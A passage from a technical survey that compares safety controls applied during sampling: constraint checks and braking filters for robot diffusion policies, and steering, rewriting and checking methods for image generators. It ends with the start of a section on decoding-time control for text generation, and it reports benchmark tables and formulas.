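CS-Pi probably succeeds on the shelf in a different way than in the cluster test. On the shelf, it used k = 50, and the average restart time in the first round was 0.994. So little noise leaves hardly any room to switch routes. More likely, each projection clears the obstacle and the last bit of denoising turns the result back into a motion that reaches the cube. With more noise, at k = 1, the policy kept drifting back into the obstacles, δ barely fell from one round to the next, and safe success dropped to 66.7%.

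The second table gives success rates on the other tasks. In the sphere tasks, a simulated arm moves between two postures among 10 or 16 spheres. In the orientation task, the arm should reach a point with its gripper facing down. The gripper's direction is a preference, so methods that need a safe set don't apply. The real arm had to put an apple on a plate. Boxes based on depth camera data enclosed the obstacles.

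| Method | 10 spheres | 16 spheres | Orientation | Real arm | Real arm, time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 8.9% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 10% | 0.069 s |
| Gradient guidance | 23.6% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 25% | 0.139 s |
| Trust Sampling | 77.0% | 38.7% | 1.1% | 20% | 0.135 s |
| Rejection sampling | 56.7% | 14.1% | does not apply | not tested | |
| Projection | 88.2% | 62.1% | does not apply | 40% | 0.099 s |
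| SafeDiffuser | 36.4% | 7.4% | does not apply | not tested | |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 61.8% | 21.9% | does not apply | not tested | |
| CS-Pi | 99.9% | 91.8% | 65.6% | 55% | 0.143 s |

For the orientation task, CS-Pi replaces projection with a step that balances minimizing an objective function against staying near the current chunk. Guidance failed on this task because its clean-sample estimate can average different solutions. An arm can often put its gripper at the same point with two different sets of joint angles, and in one example the average of the two put the gripper 31 cm from that point. CS-Pi reached the target as often as the base policy, but its joint accelerations were about 14 times higher, which a real arm might not tolerate.

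In 20 trials per method on the real arm, CS-Pi succeeded 11 times, projection 8 times, and the uncontrolled policy twice. If CS-Pi and projection were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between them would still occur about half the time. The gap between CS-Pi and the uncontrolled policy is very unlikely to be chance. The hardware test therefore shows that CS-Pi is better than using no control, but the evidence that it is better than projection comes from the simulations.

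The pass rate for single chunks can also make a policy seem closer to usable than it is. In the logs from the CS-Pi trials, 73.9% of the chunks were safe as first drawn, 21.2% became safe in the loop, and 4.8% needed the final projection. But a trial contained about 94 chunks, and a single bad one can knock over the glass.

### Why SafeDiffuser did so well and so badly

SafeDiffuser, the barrier-function sampler of Xiao and colleagues, succeeded in every 2D run but in only 13.3% of shelf runs. It reached the goal in only 16.7% of shelf runs, so most of its failures there came from not completing the task. It also collided in 19.3% of shelf runs. Its guarantee covers only waypoints and assumes that each correction is feasible and accurate, so at least one of these limits must have contributed to the collisions.

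Barrier corrections have the known fault that they don't switch a sample to another of the policy's routes. In the cluster test, SafeDiffuser moved none of the blocked draws to the open cluster. This does little harm in the 2D task, because a point left at the edge of an obstacle still has the goal ahead of it, and the policy plans again after four small steps. The fault matters more on the shelf, where the gripper has to reach a 4 cm cube and the shortest way out of a collision often leads away from the cube.

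The cube can't be the whole explanation, because the sphere tasks have nothing to grasp and SafeDiffuser scored only 36.4% and 7.4% on them. In both the sphere and shelf tasks, the policy outputs joint angles. A simple round obstacle in the room becomes a complicated curved region in the space of seven joint angles, where a linear approximation to its boundary is much less accurate. The published results don't separate the two causes, but they do show that a perfect score on a point moving in a plane is a poor predictor of performance on an arm.

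### Braking along the intended path

A filter that acts only on finished chunks can preserve a policy's behaviour better than a barrier can, if it changes the timing of the arm's movement but not its path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) call this *path-consistent safety filtering*, or PACS, in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*.

Their system turns each chunk into a list of waypoints and computes the fastest smooth trajectory through them that respects the arm's limits. Up to a thousand times a second, it considers a short stretch of this trajectory followed by a full stop along the same path. It computes every position the arm could occupy in that time and every position a nearby person or object could reach, allowing for sensor error and a maximum speed. The arm continues if the two regions don't overlap, and otherwise brakes along the last stopping trajectory that the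 filter verified. It therefore always has a verified way to stop, like the vehicles in the filter of Park and colleagues. For tasks that involve touching people, a second mode allows contact as long as the impact energy stays below an injury threshold.

Römer and colleagues ran each of three simulated tasks 100 times, with a ball moving across the table. The results table shows the share of runs that completed the task.

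| Control | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, unsafe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS controller with the filter off, unsafe | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Barrier-function filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, no contact while moving | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, limited impact energy | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Braking in PACS caused practically no loss of success. The controller scored 0.72 at best with the filter on and 0.70 with it off. The policy scored 0.91 without PACS, and Römer and colleagues attribute most of the drop to small errors in converting the policy's gripper movements into joint angles.

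Performance fell to almost nothing under the barrier filter because of distribution shift. When the ball approaches, the barrier pushes the arm sideways into a posture that appears in none of the demonstrations, so the policy hasn't learned how to act from it. Its next chunk is worse and takes the arm further from the demonstrations. Even small risks add up quickly over repeated pushes. If each push had a 5% chance of leaving the arm somewhere it couldn't recover from, only 36% of runs would get through twenty pushes.

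A braking arm stays on the path that the policy generated. Braking works only if the policy's inputs also stay familiar as the arm slows, so Römer and colleagues give the policy joint angles and camera images but no velocities. The inputs from a paused arm then resemble those from a moving arm at the same point. A policy that takes velocity as an input might not handle the pause.

On a real arm sorting blocks while a person took some of them away, PACS completed 80% of 30 runs and the barrier filter 43%. This gap is much smaller than in simulation, so barrier filters probably do better in general than their 0.04 in simulation suggests. Across four combinations of task and policy, the average success rate was 0.79 without PACS and 0.80 with it. Every run without PACS broke a safety constraint at some point, but none did with it.

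An arm that brakes for an obstacle can continue only once the obstacle moves. It can wait for a person's hand to leave, but if a wine glass is in the way, it will wait forever. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work.

### Steering towards success or ranking several actions

Engineers may also want a policy to succeed more often, or to favor one of its possible behaviors. No program can project an action chunk onto the set of successful chunks, so gradient steering and ranking several sampled chunks both need a learned scorer.

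In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) rank actions with a critic, a network that learns from recorded robot data to predict how well an action will turn out. Their method, V-GPS, needs no access to the policy's weights, and they report that one critic improved five different policies. But in one of the tests in *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) found that OpenVLA, a large robot model, performed worse in simulation with V-GPS than without it.

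Their own system samples a few actions from OpenVLA, fits a bell curve to them, draws many more candidates from the curve with almost no extra computation, and uses a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to choose one. It raised success by 9 percentage points on familiar simulated tasks and by 25 on unfamiliar real ones, though the real-world result comes from only 40 trials per method. It makes only about 1.5 decisions per second on an H100, a top-end data-centre chip. The bell curve is also a poor fit when the policy has two possible routes. If half the sampled actions go left of the glass and half go right, the curve is centred on the glass.

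Kwok and colleagues also measured how much ranking could help with a perfect scorer. With 10,000 candidates and a scorer that had access to the expert's action, OpenVLA's error fell by 59.3%. Even the best of more than 100 random actions beat a single action from OpenVLA. The difficulty is therefore in recognising good candidates rather than generating them.

Ranking can't choose an action that the policy doesn't propose. Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, tested this directly by using the same scorer both ways. They train a separate model to predict how the scene will look after an action, in the form of a list of image features ẑ. The user supplies pictures of wanted outcomes, with features z⁺, and unwanted ones, with features z⁻. The score is

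d = log Σ exp( −‖z⁺ − ẑ‖² / σ ) − log Σ exp( −‖z⁻ − ẑ‖² / σ )

where each sum runs over the pictures and σ sets how strongly the nearest ones dominate. DynaGuide adds the gradient of d to each denoising step, and repeats each step four times to keep the sample stable. The alternative draws five actions and keeps the one with the highest d, so the two make similar numbers of policy calls. Du and Song train the prediction model on noisy actions as well as clean ones, which lets it score a noisy state without a clean-sample estimate. Without that training, steering worked far less well.

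On drawers, doors, switches and buttons, DynaGuide produced the wanted behaviour in 70% of runs on average, 8.7 times the base policy's rate. With small cubes in random positions, steering still helped, but ranking did no better than the base policy. The difference was clearest for rare behaviours. When Du and Song removed 99% of the examples of turning on a switch from the policy's training data, DynaGuide still turned the switch on in 40% of runs and outperformed ranking. Five draws are too few to find rare behaviours reliably. If a behaviour makes up 2% of the policy's draws, a batch of five contains it only 10% of the time, and even a batch of 50 misses it in more than a third of cases.

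*PPGuide* (Wang, Jha and colleagues, 2026) steers with less information, using only a record of which runs succeeded. One network learns which chunks best predict each run's outcome. A second learns to recognise chunks linked to success or failure, and its gradient steers every other denoising step, pushing more strongly away from failure than towards success. Over eight tasks and two versions of the base policy, after a search for good settings, the success rate changed by −2 to +12 percentage points, with an average of about 5. The paper does not compare this method with ranking.

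Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *RoboIRS*, using 15 tasks with altered scenes and 150 runs per task. They used π0.5, a large flow policy that also controlled the real arm in the CS-Pi tests.

| Method | Average success | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 44.4% | 134 ms |
| Gradient guidance | 43.6% | 138 ms |
| Best of 16 | 58.6% | 1,075 ms |
| Steering of internal activations | 66.2% | 136 ms |

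Here, ranking beat guidance by 15 points. Lei and colleagues found that their guidance classifier relied mostly on the scene and hardly on the action, so its gradient gave little information about how to change the action. Du and Song, by contrast, checked that their prediction model depended strongly on the action. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. It also suggests a quick test to run before building either system, which is to vary the action in a fixed scene and see whether the score changes.

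The last row shows the method Lei and colleagues propose, which adds a fixed vector to the activations inside the policy's network at the final denoising step. The vector comes from a simple classifier that separates up to ten successful runs of a task from up to ten failed ones. The method adds almost no delay, but every task needs its own vector and a search for the best strength. A vector made for one version of a task can do harm in another. One vector stopped the policy from picking up butter instead of soup, but lowered success in a scene where the policy confused the soup with salad dressing. Ranking still won on 7 of the 15 tasks, a fairly even split that the average doesn't show.

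### What is left to steer in a one-step policy

A policy that samples in one step turns a noise vector x directly into a chunk, leaving only x to adjust. Chen and colleagues search for an x whose chunk meets the constraints, using gradient descent on

J(x) = Σ max( λ_j · c_j, 0 ) + λ_reg · ( ‖x‖²/D − 1 )²

Each c_j is positive when the predicted motion breaks constraint j, and D is the number of entries in x. The last term keeps x about as long as a typical noise vector, because the squared length of random noise in D dimensions is close to D. The search runs 8 to 32 candidates in parallel. Once the part of a chunk that the robot will execute is safe, the search picks the safe candidate that has moved least from its starting noise. Half of the candidates carry over to the next decision.

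The next table compares this with other controls on two simulated tasks, each with 50 runs. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target past two obstacles. The second task is a set of ten household jobs with a moving obstacle. A run with any violation scores zero.

| Method | Push-T: score | Push-T: runs with a violation | Push-T: time | Ten jobs: success | Ten jobs: runs with a violation | Ten jobs: time |
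|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy | 15.1 | 76% | 0.01 s | 8% | 92% | 0.12 s |
| Best of 32 | 28.8 | 54% | 0.01 s | 6% | 94% | 0.15 s |
| Projection | 46.6 | 28% | 0.01 s | 60% | 14% | 2.22 s |
| Guidance on a ten-step policy | 64.3 | 6% | 0.09 s | 60% | 18% | 0.57 s |
| Noise search, 32 candidates | 69.3 | 0% | 0.03 s | 82% | 2% | 0.48 s |

Best of 32 hardly helped because almost none of the 32 chunks was safe. Projection violated the constraints in Push-T because its waypoints, though clear of the obstacles, lay right on the boundary, and the controller could not follow them exactly. In a third task, carrying a can upright past a moving obstacle, projection and the noise search each succeeded 90% of the time, but projection had a few more violations. On a real arm, the noise search succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, best of 32 in 4 and the unsteered policy in 2.

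The search only loosely keeps actions close to those the policy usually produces. Its last term controls the length of x but not its direction, so the search can choose an x whose chunk the policy would almost never produce. It also needs a model of how the robot will respond to commands, and it cannot find a motion that the policy is unable to make. On the ten jobs, each decision took an average of 0.48 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.76, so some decisions took far longer than the mean.

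### A procedure for choosing

Moving obstacles are the first consideration, because they require a check that runs faster than any policy can sample. If people can reach into an arm's workspace and the arm can safely wait for them to move, it needs a filter like PACS, whatever else controls it. A vehicle that may have to swerve can use the filter of Park and colleagues, provided the filter's time horizon is longer than the vehicle's stopping time. If the application needs a guarantee, these filters also provide one, but it holds only while the robot's model, the sensor errors and the speeds of other objects stay within the limits the engineers assumed. CS-Pi can't replace these filters, because Bhattacharya and colleagues measured the scene only once per run and tested only stationary obstacles.

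If the obstacles don't move, the next step is to measure the pass rate per chunk in the hardest part of the task, such as when the gripper passes the glass, because an average over the whole run is too optimistic. At a pass rate of 30%, nine draws give a 96% chance of a safe chunk, but over 24 such chunks the chance that all of them succeed is only 37%. Twenty draws raise the chance to 99.9% per chunk and about 98% for the run. If that many draws fit on the graphics card at once, rejection sampling is the simplest choice and doesn't change the policy's behaviour. At a pass rate of 10%, the same reliability takes 66 draws, and other methods become more attractive.

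The control frequency limits how long either method can take. The real-arm policies of Römer and colleagues execute six actions of 33 milliseconds from each chunk, so they need a new chunk every 0.2 seconds. On the hardware in the studies above, CS-Pi on the real arm would barely meet that deadline, and best of 16 would take five times too long. Engineers should measure the slowest decision times as well as the average, and decide what the arm does while it waits for the next chunk.

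CS-Pi has the best evidence for a multi-step policy when safe chunks are rare and a program can quickly find the nearest one. k = 50 is a reasonable starting point because it came within 1.2 percentage points of the best setting on most of the simulated tasks, although the right value depends on the units of the actions. A one-step policy calls for noise search. If there is a smooth cost function but no usable projection, the remaining option is guidance, with a check on every finished chunk. For goals that can be measured only with a learned scorer, ranking suits behaviours that the policy already shows fairly often, and gradient steering suits rare ones if the score changes with the action.

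Sometimes the policy cannot generate a safe motion. In CS-Pi, δ stops shrinking from one round to the next when this happens. The arm should then stop and alert a person, because the final projection would execute a motion the policy never learned, and on the real arm the projected motions still overlapped the obstacles.

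## Choosing between them for unsafe images

Blocking an output and generating another is more practical for images than for robots. An image service whose filter rejects a picture can generate a new one, reword the request or return nothing, while a robot whose filter rejects an action still has an arm in mid-air. Methods that move an output to the nearest safe point are less practical for images, because no program can compute the distance from a picture to the nearest one without gore.

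Most users aren't trying to get unsafe pictures, but they sometimes get gore or nudity when they ask for a battlefield or a beach. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a test set of real-world prompts that tend to produce such pictures. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) ran I2P on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and detectors flagged 36% of the pictures.

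### A black square or another picture

Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker, which compares the finished picture with stored representations of unwanted concepts. If any match is close enough, it replaces the picture with a black square. According to *So you want to add AI image generation to your website?*, a developer's thread, the checker covers only sexual content, so gore gets through. The developer also complains that users who ask for something innocent unexpectedly get an error or a black square.

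Steering is meant to produce an acceptable picture in the first place, while a checker replaces pictures it flags with black squares. Which works better can depend on how one counts those squares. Suppose 36 of 100 unsteered pictures are unsafe, and the checker blacks out 30 of them along with 3 good ones. Users receive 6 unsafe pictures, 61 good ones and 33 black squares. If steering instead gives them 10 unsafe pictures and 90 good ones, they receive more good pictures than with the checker but also more unsafe ones, since a black square contains no nudity.

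A study can also leave blocked requests out of its quality scores, which hides the damage done by blocking harmless ones. Lee and colleagues warn about this for systems that screen requests, such as GuardT2I. GuardT2I's pictures matched their requests almost as well as the base model's, but their FID (distance from a set of real photographs) was 38.7, against 32.3 for the base model. Lee and colleagues attribute such a rise to blocked harmless requests, because the remaining pictures no longer cover the full range of subjects.

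A service can redraw the image with fresh noise instead of showing the black square. At a failure rate of 36%, this takes 1.6 draws on average if every request is equally likely to fail. None of the comparisons below includes a checker that redraws, so they can't show whether steering is better than that.

### Pushing away from an unsafe concept

Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, first appeared in November 2022 and is the starting point for most later work. It extends classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. SLD makes a third prediction from a text that lists unwanted content, and subtracts its direction:

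ε̂ = ε(x_t, blank) + s · [ ε(x_t, prompt) − ε(x_t, blank) − μ · ( ε(x_t, unsafe) − ε(x_t, blank) ) ]

The weight μ has a separate value for every entry of the noisy state. Let d = ε(x_t, prompt) − ε(x_t, unsafe) at one entry. Then

μ = min(1, k·|d|) if d < λ, and 0 otherwise

where k and λ are settings. The idea is to push only where the picture is heading towards the unsafe concept.

Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, point out that SLD's formula can give less weight to entries closer to the unsafe prediction, when it should give more. With k = 100 and λ = 0.01, an entry with d = −0.001 almost matches the unsafe prediction but gets a weight of 0.1, while an entry with d = −0.5 is far from it and gets the full weight of 1. The cap of 1 also limits how strongly the formula can steer the most dangerous requests. At SLD's maximum setting, Yu and Moon found images that differed greatly from the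 originals but were just as unsafe.

SAFREE, from October 2024, changes the text representation instead. A text-to-image model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. As *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) explains, SAFREE uses the embeddings of unsafe words to define a subspace, and filters the prompt's tokens that come close to it. In the simplest case there is one unsafe direction u of length 1, and projection replaces an embedding e with

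e − (e·u) · u

which keeps everything in e except its component along u. SAFREE also adjusts how strongly the network attends to different parts of the prompt during sampling. But it decides which tokens to filter from the words alone. If an innocent prompt happens to produce a gory picture, the text gives it little to detect.

### Adapting the push to the request and the picture

SP-Guard, Yu and Moon's own method, keeps SLD's subtraction and changes the weight. During the first 10 of 50 sampling steps it only measures. It compares the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture with the direction of each unsafe concept, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). The highest average over those steps is the risk score P. After that, the weight is

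μ = λ(t) · max(0, P) · M

The mask M is between 1 and 2 for the 10% of entries that the unsafe concept affects most, and zero for the rest. The factor λ(t) starts at 4 and later drops to 1 to avoid visible artefacts. While λ(t) is 4, a mask value of 1.5 gives a push of 0.6 for a request with P = 0.1 and 3.6 for one with P = 0.6, which is well above SLD's cap.

Na and colleagues let a detector look at the picture as it forms. Their method, STG, computes the clean-sample estimate x̂₀ at each step, scores its safety with a function g, and changes the text embedding c in the direction that raises the score:

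c ← c + ρ · ∇_c g( x̂₀(x_t, c) )

For nudity, g is minus the sum of the confidence scores for the body parts that the detector NudeNet finds. For violence, g is minus the picture's similarity to the words "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror", as measured by CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. STG skips the update when the estimate already looks safe.

The detector can misjudge the estimate because the estimate is an average of the possible pictures. Na and colleagues show that the error in the safety score is at most the detector's sensitivity times the average distance between the possible pictures and their mean. This distance shrinks as the noise falls.

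They also tested whether changing the text embedding or the noisy state works better, using the same detector for both. On harmless captions, pushing the noisy state raised the FID from 23.2 to 26.9, while changing the embedding lowered it to 22.0. A likely reason is that the network can still draw the kind of picture a changed embedding describes, whereas a direct push can add patterns that no text would produce. But computing the gradient raised memory use for a batch of four pictures from 8 to 45 gigabytes, or to 23 with half-precision arithmetic. Sampling took 24 to 51 seconds in full precision, depending on the settings, compared with 16 for the base model and 23 for SLD.

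*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a second correction on top of SLD or SAFREE. It addresses requests in which harmful and harmless content overlap, such as an underwear advertisement. At each step, it compares a candidate correction v with h, the direction in which the request itself moves the picture. If the two overlap, v would also remove something the user asked for, so the method subtracts some or all of the overlap:

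v − γ · ( v·h / ‖h‖² ) · h

where γ rises from 0 to 1 with the amount of overlap. If no candidate is compatible enough with the request, it makes no extra correction and leaves the ordinary SLD or SAFREE step. It also fades the extra correction during roughly the last quarter of the run.

### Rewriting risky requests and checking the picture

SPOT, the method of Lee and colleagues, leaves the sampler alone. A language model proposes rewrites of a risky request and gives each one a risk score u between 0 and 1. SPOT picks the rewrite with the lowest

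J = distance from the original request + 20 · max( u − 0.05, 0 )

where the distance is the angle between sentence embeddings. Leaving a request with u = 0.9 unchanged costs 17. A rewrite at distance 0.2 with u = 0.10 costs 1.2, and one at distance 0.4 with u = 0.04 costs 0.4, so SPOT chooses the last. The generator then draws the picture, and a vision-language model accepts or rejects it. After a rejection SPOT starts again with new rewrites.

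SPOT filters finished images and redraws those that fail, but it also rewrites the request. Rewriting makes a large difference when the filter is strict. Lee and colleagues drew one picture for each of 1,000 unsafe requests without rewriting the requests, and only 4.4% passed SPOT's check. At that rate, redrawing alone would take an average of 23 draws if all requests were equally hard, and more if they weren't. With rewriting, SPOT averaged 1.78 attempts.

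The method found an acceptable picture for 96.4% of requests within its limit. For the remaining 3.6%, it returns the last picture even though its own checker rejected it. A service should return a refusal instead.

Lee and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much any control must change a model's output distribution. If a request produces unsafe pictures 36% of the time, removing them all changes the distribution by at least 0.36 in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of pictures. Rejection sampling with a perfect check changes it by exactly 0.36. For a harmless request the minimum is zero, so any change is avoidable.

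### Results on risky requests

The table covers risky requests, excluding those written to defeat a safeguard. CoPro is a set of prompts in seven categories, including violence and harassment. The last two columns come from a separate test on harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and higher is better. The studies used different detectors and numbers of pictures, so results are comparable only within a study.

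| Study, base model and risky requests | Control | Unsafe rate, risky requests | FID, harmless requests | CLIP score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Moon, Stable Diffusion 1.4, I2P | None | 25.2% | 19.4 | 31.0 |
| | SLD, medium | 15.3% | 22.5 | 30.3 |
| | SLD, maximum | 10.0% | 33.9 | 28.8 |
| | SP-Guard | 11.2% | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| *Decoupled Safety Control*, Stable Diffusion 1.4, CoPro | None | 22.3% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
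| | SLD | 17.0% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| | SLD with decoupled control | 13.1% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| | SAFREE | 15.3% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| | SAFREE with decoupled control | 8.8% | 21.0 | 30.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5, I2P | None | 36% | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| | SLD | 19% | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| | SAFREE | 9% | 37.9 | 32.0 |
| | SPOT | 6% | 32.5 | 33.4 |

Every method reduced unsafe pictures, but none came close to eliminating them. Even in the best steering results, roughly one risky request in ten still produced an unsafe picture, so a steered generator still needs a checker. SPOT had the lowest rate of unsafe pictures in its study and almost no effect on harmless requests. Lee and colleagues scored it with detectors other than the one it uses to accept pictures, which makes the result more credible.

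STG has no row in the table because Na and colleagues took their nudity and violence prompts from attack sets, so their results are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary requests. They did test newer generators than Stable Diffusion 1.4, the 2022 model used in the main tests of SP-Guard and decoupled control. On violent prompts, STG's strongest setting raised the share of safe pictures from 11% to 70% on FLUX and from 4% to 77% on SDXL. SPOT also worked on SDXL, where it cut the unsafe rate on I2P from 31% to 4%.

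Automatic detectors can overstate an improvement. Adding decoupled control to SAFREE cut the unsafe rate on CoPro by 42% according to the original classifier. Human labels showed a reduction of only 18%, from 13.0% to 10.7%. For SLD, the human labels showed a larger improvement than the classifier did.

Na and colleagues used the nudity detector NudeNet both to steer and to score, and acknowledge that this could bias their results. They rescored their pictures with a second detector, and STG still did better than the other methods when they changed the pictures by similar amounts.

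### What steering does to harmless requests

Schramowski and colleagues reported that SLD did not harm overall image quality or the match with the text, but later studies found that it did reduce image quality. In Yu and Moon's measurements, the FID on harmless captions rose by 1.3 at SLD's weakest setting and by 14.5 at its strongest. Studies also differ on whether SLD or SAFREE raises the FID more. Na and colleagues found increases of 1.1 for SLD and 5.2 for SAFREE, while *Decoupled Safety Control* reported 11.4 for SLD and 0.3 for SAFREE. Differences in settings and in the list of unwanted content probably explain much of this, so a builder can learn little from a published ranking of the two methods about how they would behave in another system.

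A lower FID than the base model's is also a concern, because it shows that the safeguard changed the images produced for harmless requests. STG lowered the FID from 23.2 to 22.0, and SAFREE with decoupled control lowered it from 25.0 to 21.0. The images became more like the reference photographs, but their CLIP scores fell, so on average they matched their captions slightly less well.

A more direct method is to start the base model and the steered model from the same noise and compare the two pictures. Yu and Moon do this with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference on which 0 means identical. On I2P, SP-Guard's pictures differed from the originals by 0.39 and those from SLD's maximum setting by 0.56, with similar unsafe rates. SP-Guard's mask therefore preserves more of the picture. Some change is necessary on I2P because its requests are risky, whereas the ideal score on harmless requests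 is 0.

SPOT left 97.7% of harmless requests unchanged, compared with only 54.9% for IPR, another method that rewrites requests and checks the pictures.

### When in the run to push

Because a picture's layout settles early, a late push may damage details without changing what the picture shows. Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, try to work out when a push is necessary. Their method steers away from a stored set of unsafe pictures y_i. The push on a noisy state x is proportional to

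Z(x) · ( x − Σ w_i y_i )

where the weights w_i favour the stored pictures nearest to x, and Z(x) shrinks as x moves away from all of them. The method applies this push only in roughly the first fifth of the run.

The justification for the early window is a theorem about a safety margin h, which is negative for unsafe states and positive for safe ones. The theorem gives earlier pushes more weight, on the grounds that the sampler's own motion amplifies them. This is reasonable while the state is unsafe. But once the state is safe, the theorem's assumptions also allow the sampler to pull it back towards the boundary, in which case later pushes count for more.

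The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the state starts on the boundary, where h = 0, and is pushed at a constant rate of 1 for one unit of time while the sampler pulls it back at a rate of 2h. The formula gives a guaranteed margin of 3.2, but the state reaches only 0.43. The argument for switching the push off afterwards also assumes that a safe state will stay safe without it.

The case for an early window therefore depends on the experiments. Kim and colleagues added their method to SAFREE and tried several windows on prompts designed to produce nudity. They got the fewest unsafe pictures when the push covered only the first 20% or 40% of the run. This remained true when they kept the total amount of pushing constant. When they kept the strength per step constant instead, longer windows produced more unsafe pictures, which their theory doesn't explain.

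The evidence on image quality comes from other tasks. One test pushed Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of ordinary objects away from training photographs to increase variety. The FID, where lower is better, was 29.8 without any push, 32.0 with an early push and 37.3 with a push throughout sampling. The pictures also matched the text less closely, with CLIP scores falling from 31.5 to 30.8 with the early push and 30.4 with the push throughout. Another test steered a model away from pictures it had memorised. Pushing early and pushing throughout reduced copying by almost the same amount, but the FID was 32.4 with the early push and 43.1 with the push throughout. Pushing throughout damaged pictures in both tests, though neither measured its effect when the target is nudity.

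The best window for steering also depends on the method, so a builder should tune it. SP-Guard only measures during the first fifth of the run, which is when Kim and colleagues steer, yet it still cut the unsafe rate on I2P by more than half. In its usual nudity setting, STG skips the first few steps and continues almost to the end.

Fast generators may take too few steps for a short guidance window to work. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) reports that with four sampling steps, none falls within Safety-Guided Flow's early guidance window. Short windows usually failed to suppress unsafe content in such models, so the paper's tests applied guidance throughout sampling, which Kim and colleagues found harmful to quality.

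### What to measure before choosing

The service should first collect a sample of its own requests and make several pictures for each, with the generator and step count it will use. People should label the pictures, because a detector's errors can differ between methods. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, NudeNet flagged 29.7% of one set of pictures made with SLD and Safety-Guided Flow, while people flagged 44.1%. With SLD and decoupled control, NudeNet flagged 16.9% and people 15.3%. Kim and colleagues had chosen the stored unsafe pictures for Safety-Guided Flow by a nudity score, apparently from NudeNet, which may be why NudeNet underestimated how many of that method's pictures were unsafe.

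Generating several pictures per request shows whether failures are concentrated in certain requests. If most requests that go wrong produce an acceptable picture within two or three tries, checking each picture and redrawing the rejected ones is enough, and the sampler stays unchanged. If some requests fail almost every time, the service can rewrite those requests or steer sampling for them, then check the result.

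Harmless requests need their own test, which compares images made with and without the control from the same starting noise. SPOT rewrote 2.3% of harmless captions. If a system rewrote harmless requests at that rate and 1% of all requests were risky, it would rewrite more than twice as many harmless requests as there were risky ones. Many of the rewritten requests may still give good pictures, so people should judge how many of those pictures have lost something the user asked for.

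The builder should then test every method on the same full list of requests and separately count acceptable pictures that match the request, acceptable pictures that don't, unsafe pictures and refusals. A black square should count as a refusal, and its request should stay in the total. The builder also needs to measure waiting time, including redraws, and peak memory. Peak memory alone may determine whether STG is an option.

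## Choosing between them for text

Any control that acts on a partial response must estimate how the response is likely to end. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a response that opens "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

### How likely a partial response is to end well

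For text, the value function takes a prompt x and a prefix, meaning the tokens written so far:

V(x, y_≤t) = Pr( the finished response passes | x, y_≤t )

The probability assumes that the unmodified base model writes the rest. V is the counterpart of h for noisy states, and Bayes' rule again gives the exact correction:

steered probability of y_t = p(y_t | x, y_<t) · V(x, y_≤t) / V(x, y_<t)

Following this rule at every token would produce the restricted distribution without discarding any responses, but V is hard to compute. An exact calculation requires adding up the probabilities of all acceptable continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical. Estimating V by sampling is also slow, since twenty trial completions for each of 40 candidate tokens would mean generating 800 completions to choose one token. Practical methods therefore ignore V or train a small network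 to predict it.

In *token masking*, software works out which tokens can still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest. Engineers use it mostly to enforce formats, such as program code that must parse. Any text the model completes is then valid, although *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that masking doesn't guarantee that the model will finish or that the program will do the right thing.

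Masking also distorts the proportions among valid texts, because it treats a token that almost never leads to a valid ending like one that nearly always does. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with 17 equally likely valid strings, so each should have probability 1/17. If only one of them starts with 0 and the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the first token, masking would produce that string half the time. According to *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), exact conditioning has to weight each token by the model's probability of then completing the text successfully, which is V again.

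*Exponential reweighting* multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV) and rescales, where λ sets the strength. At each step, this maximises the average value minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the base model. A related method, ARGS, instead adds the weighted value to the probability of each of the K most likely tokens, giving p + w·V, where w sets the strength, and picks the token with the highest score. This removes the randomness of ordinary sampling even when every candidate is safe.

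*Value filtering* removes tokens whose value is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others alone.

To see how these rules differ, suppose a response consists of a first token and an ending. The first token is equally likely to be A or B. A leads to a safe ending 2% of the time and B 98% of the time.

| Rule | Responses that start with A | Responses that are safe |
|---|---|---|
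| Base model | 50% | 50% |
| Redrawing whole responses until one is safe | 2% | 100% |
| Masking unsafe endings | 50% | 100% |
| Reweighting by exp(λV), λ = 5 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| Removing tokens with V below 0.1 | 0% | 100% |

Masking leaves A at 50% because a safe ending is still possible after A. It acts only at the ending, where it forces the model to write a continuation it would otherwise have written one time in fifty. Like a projected robot motion, the result is safe but implausible.

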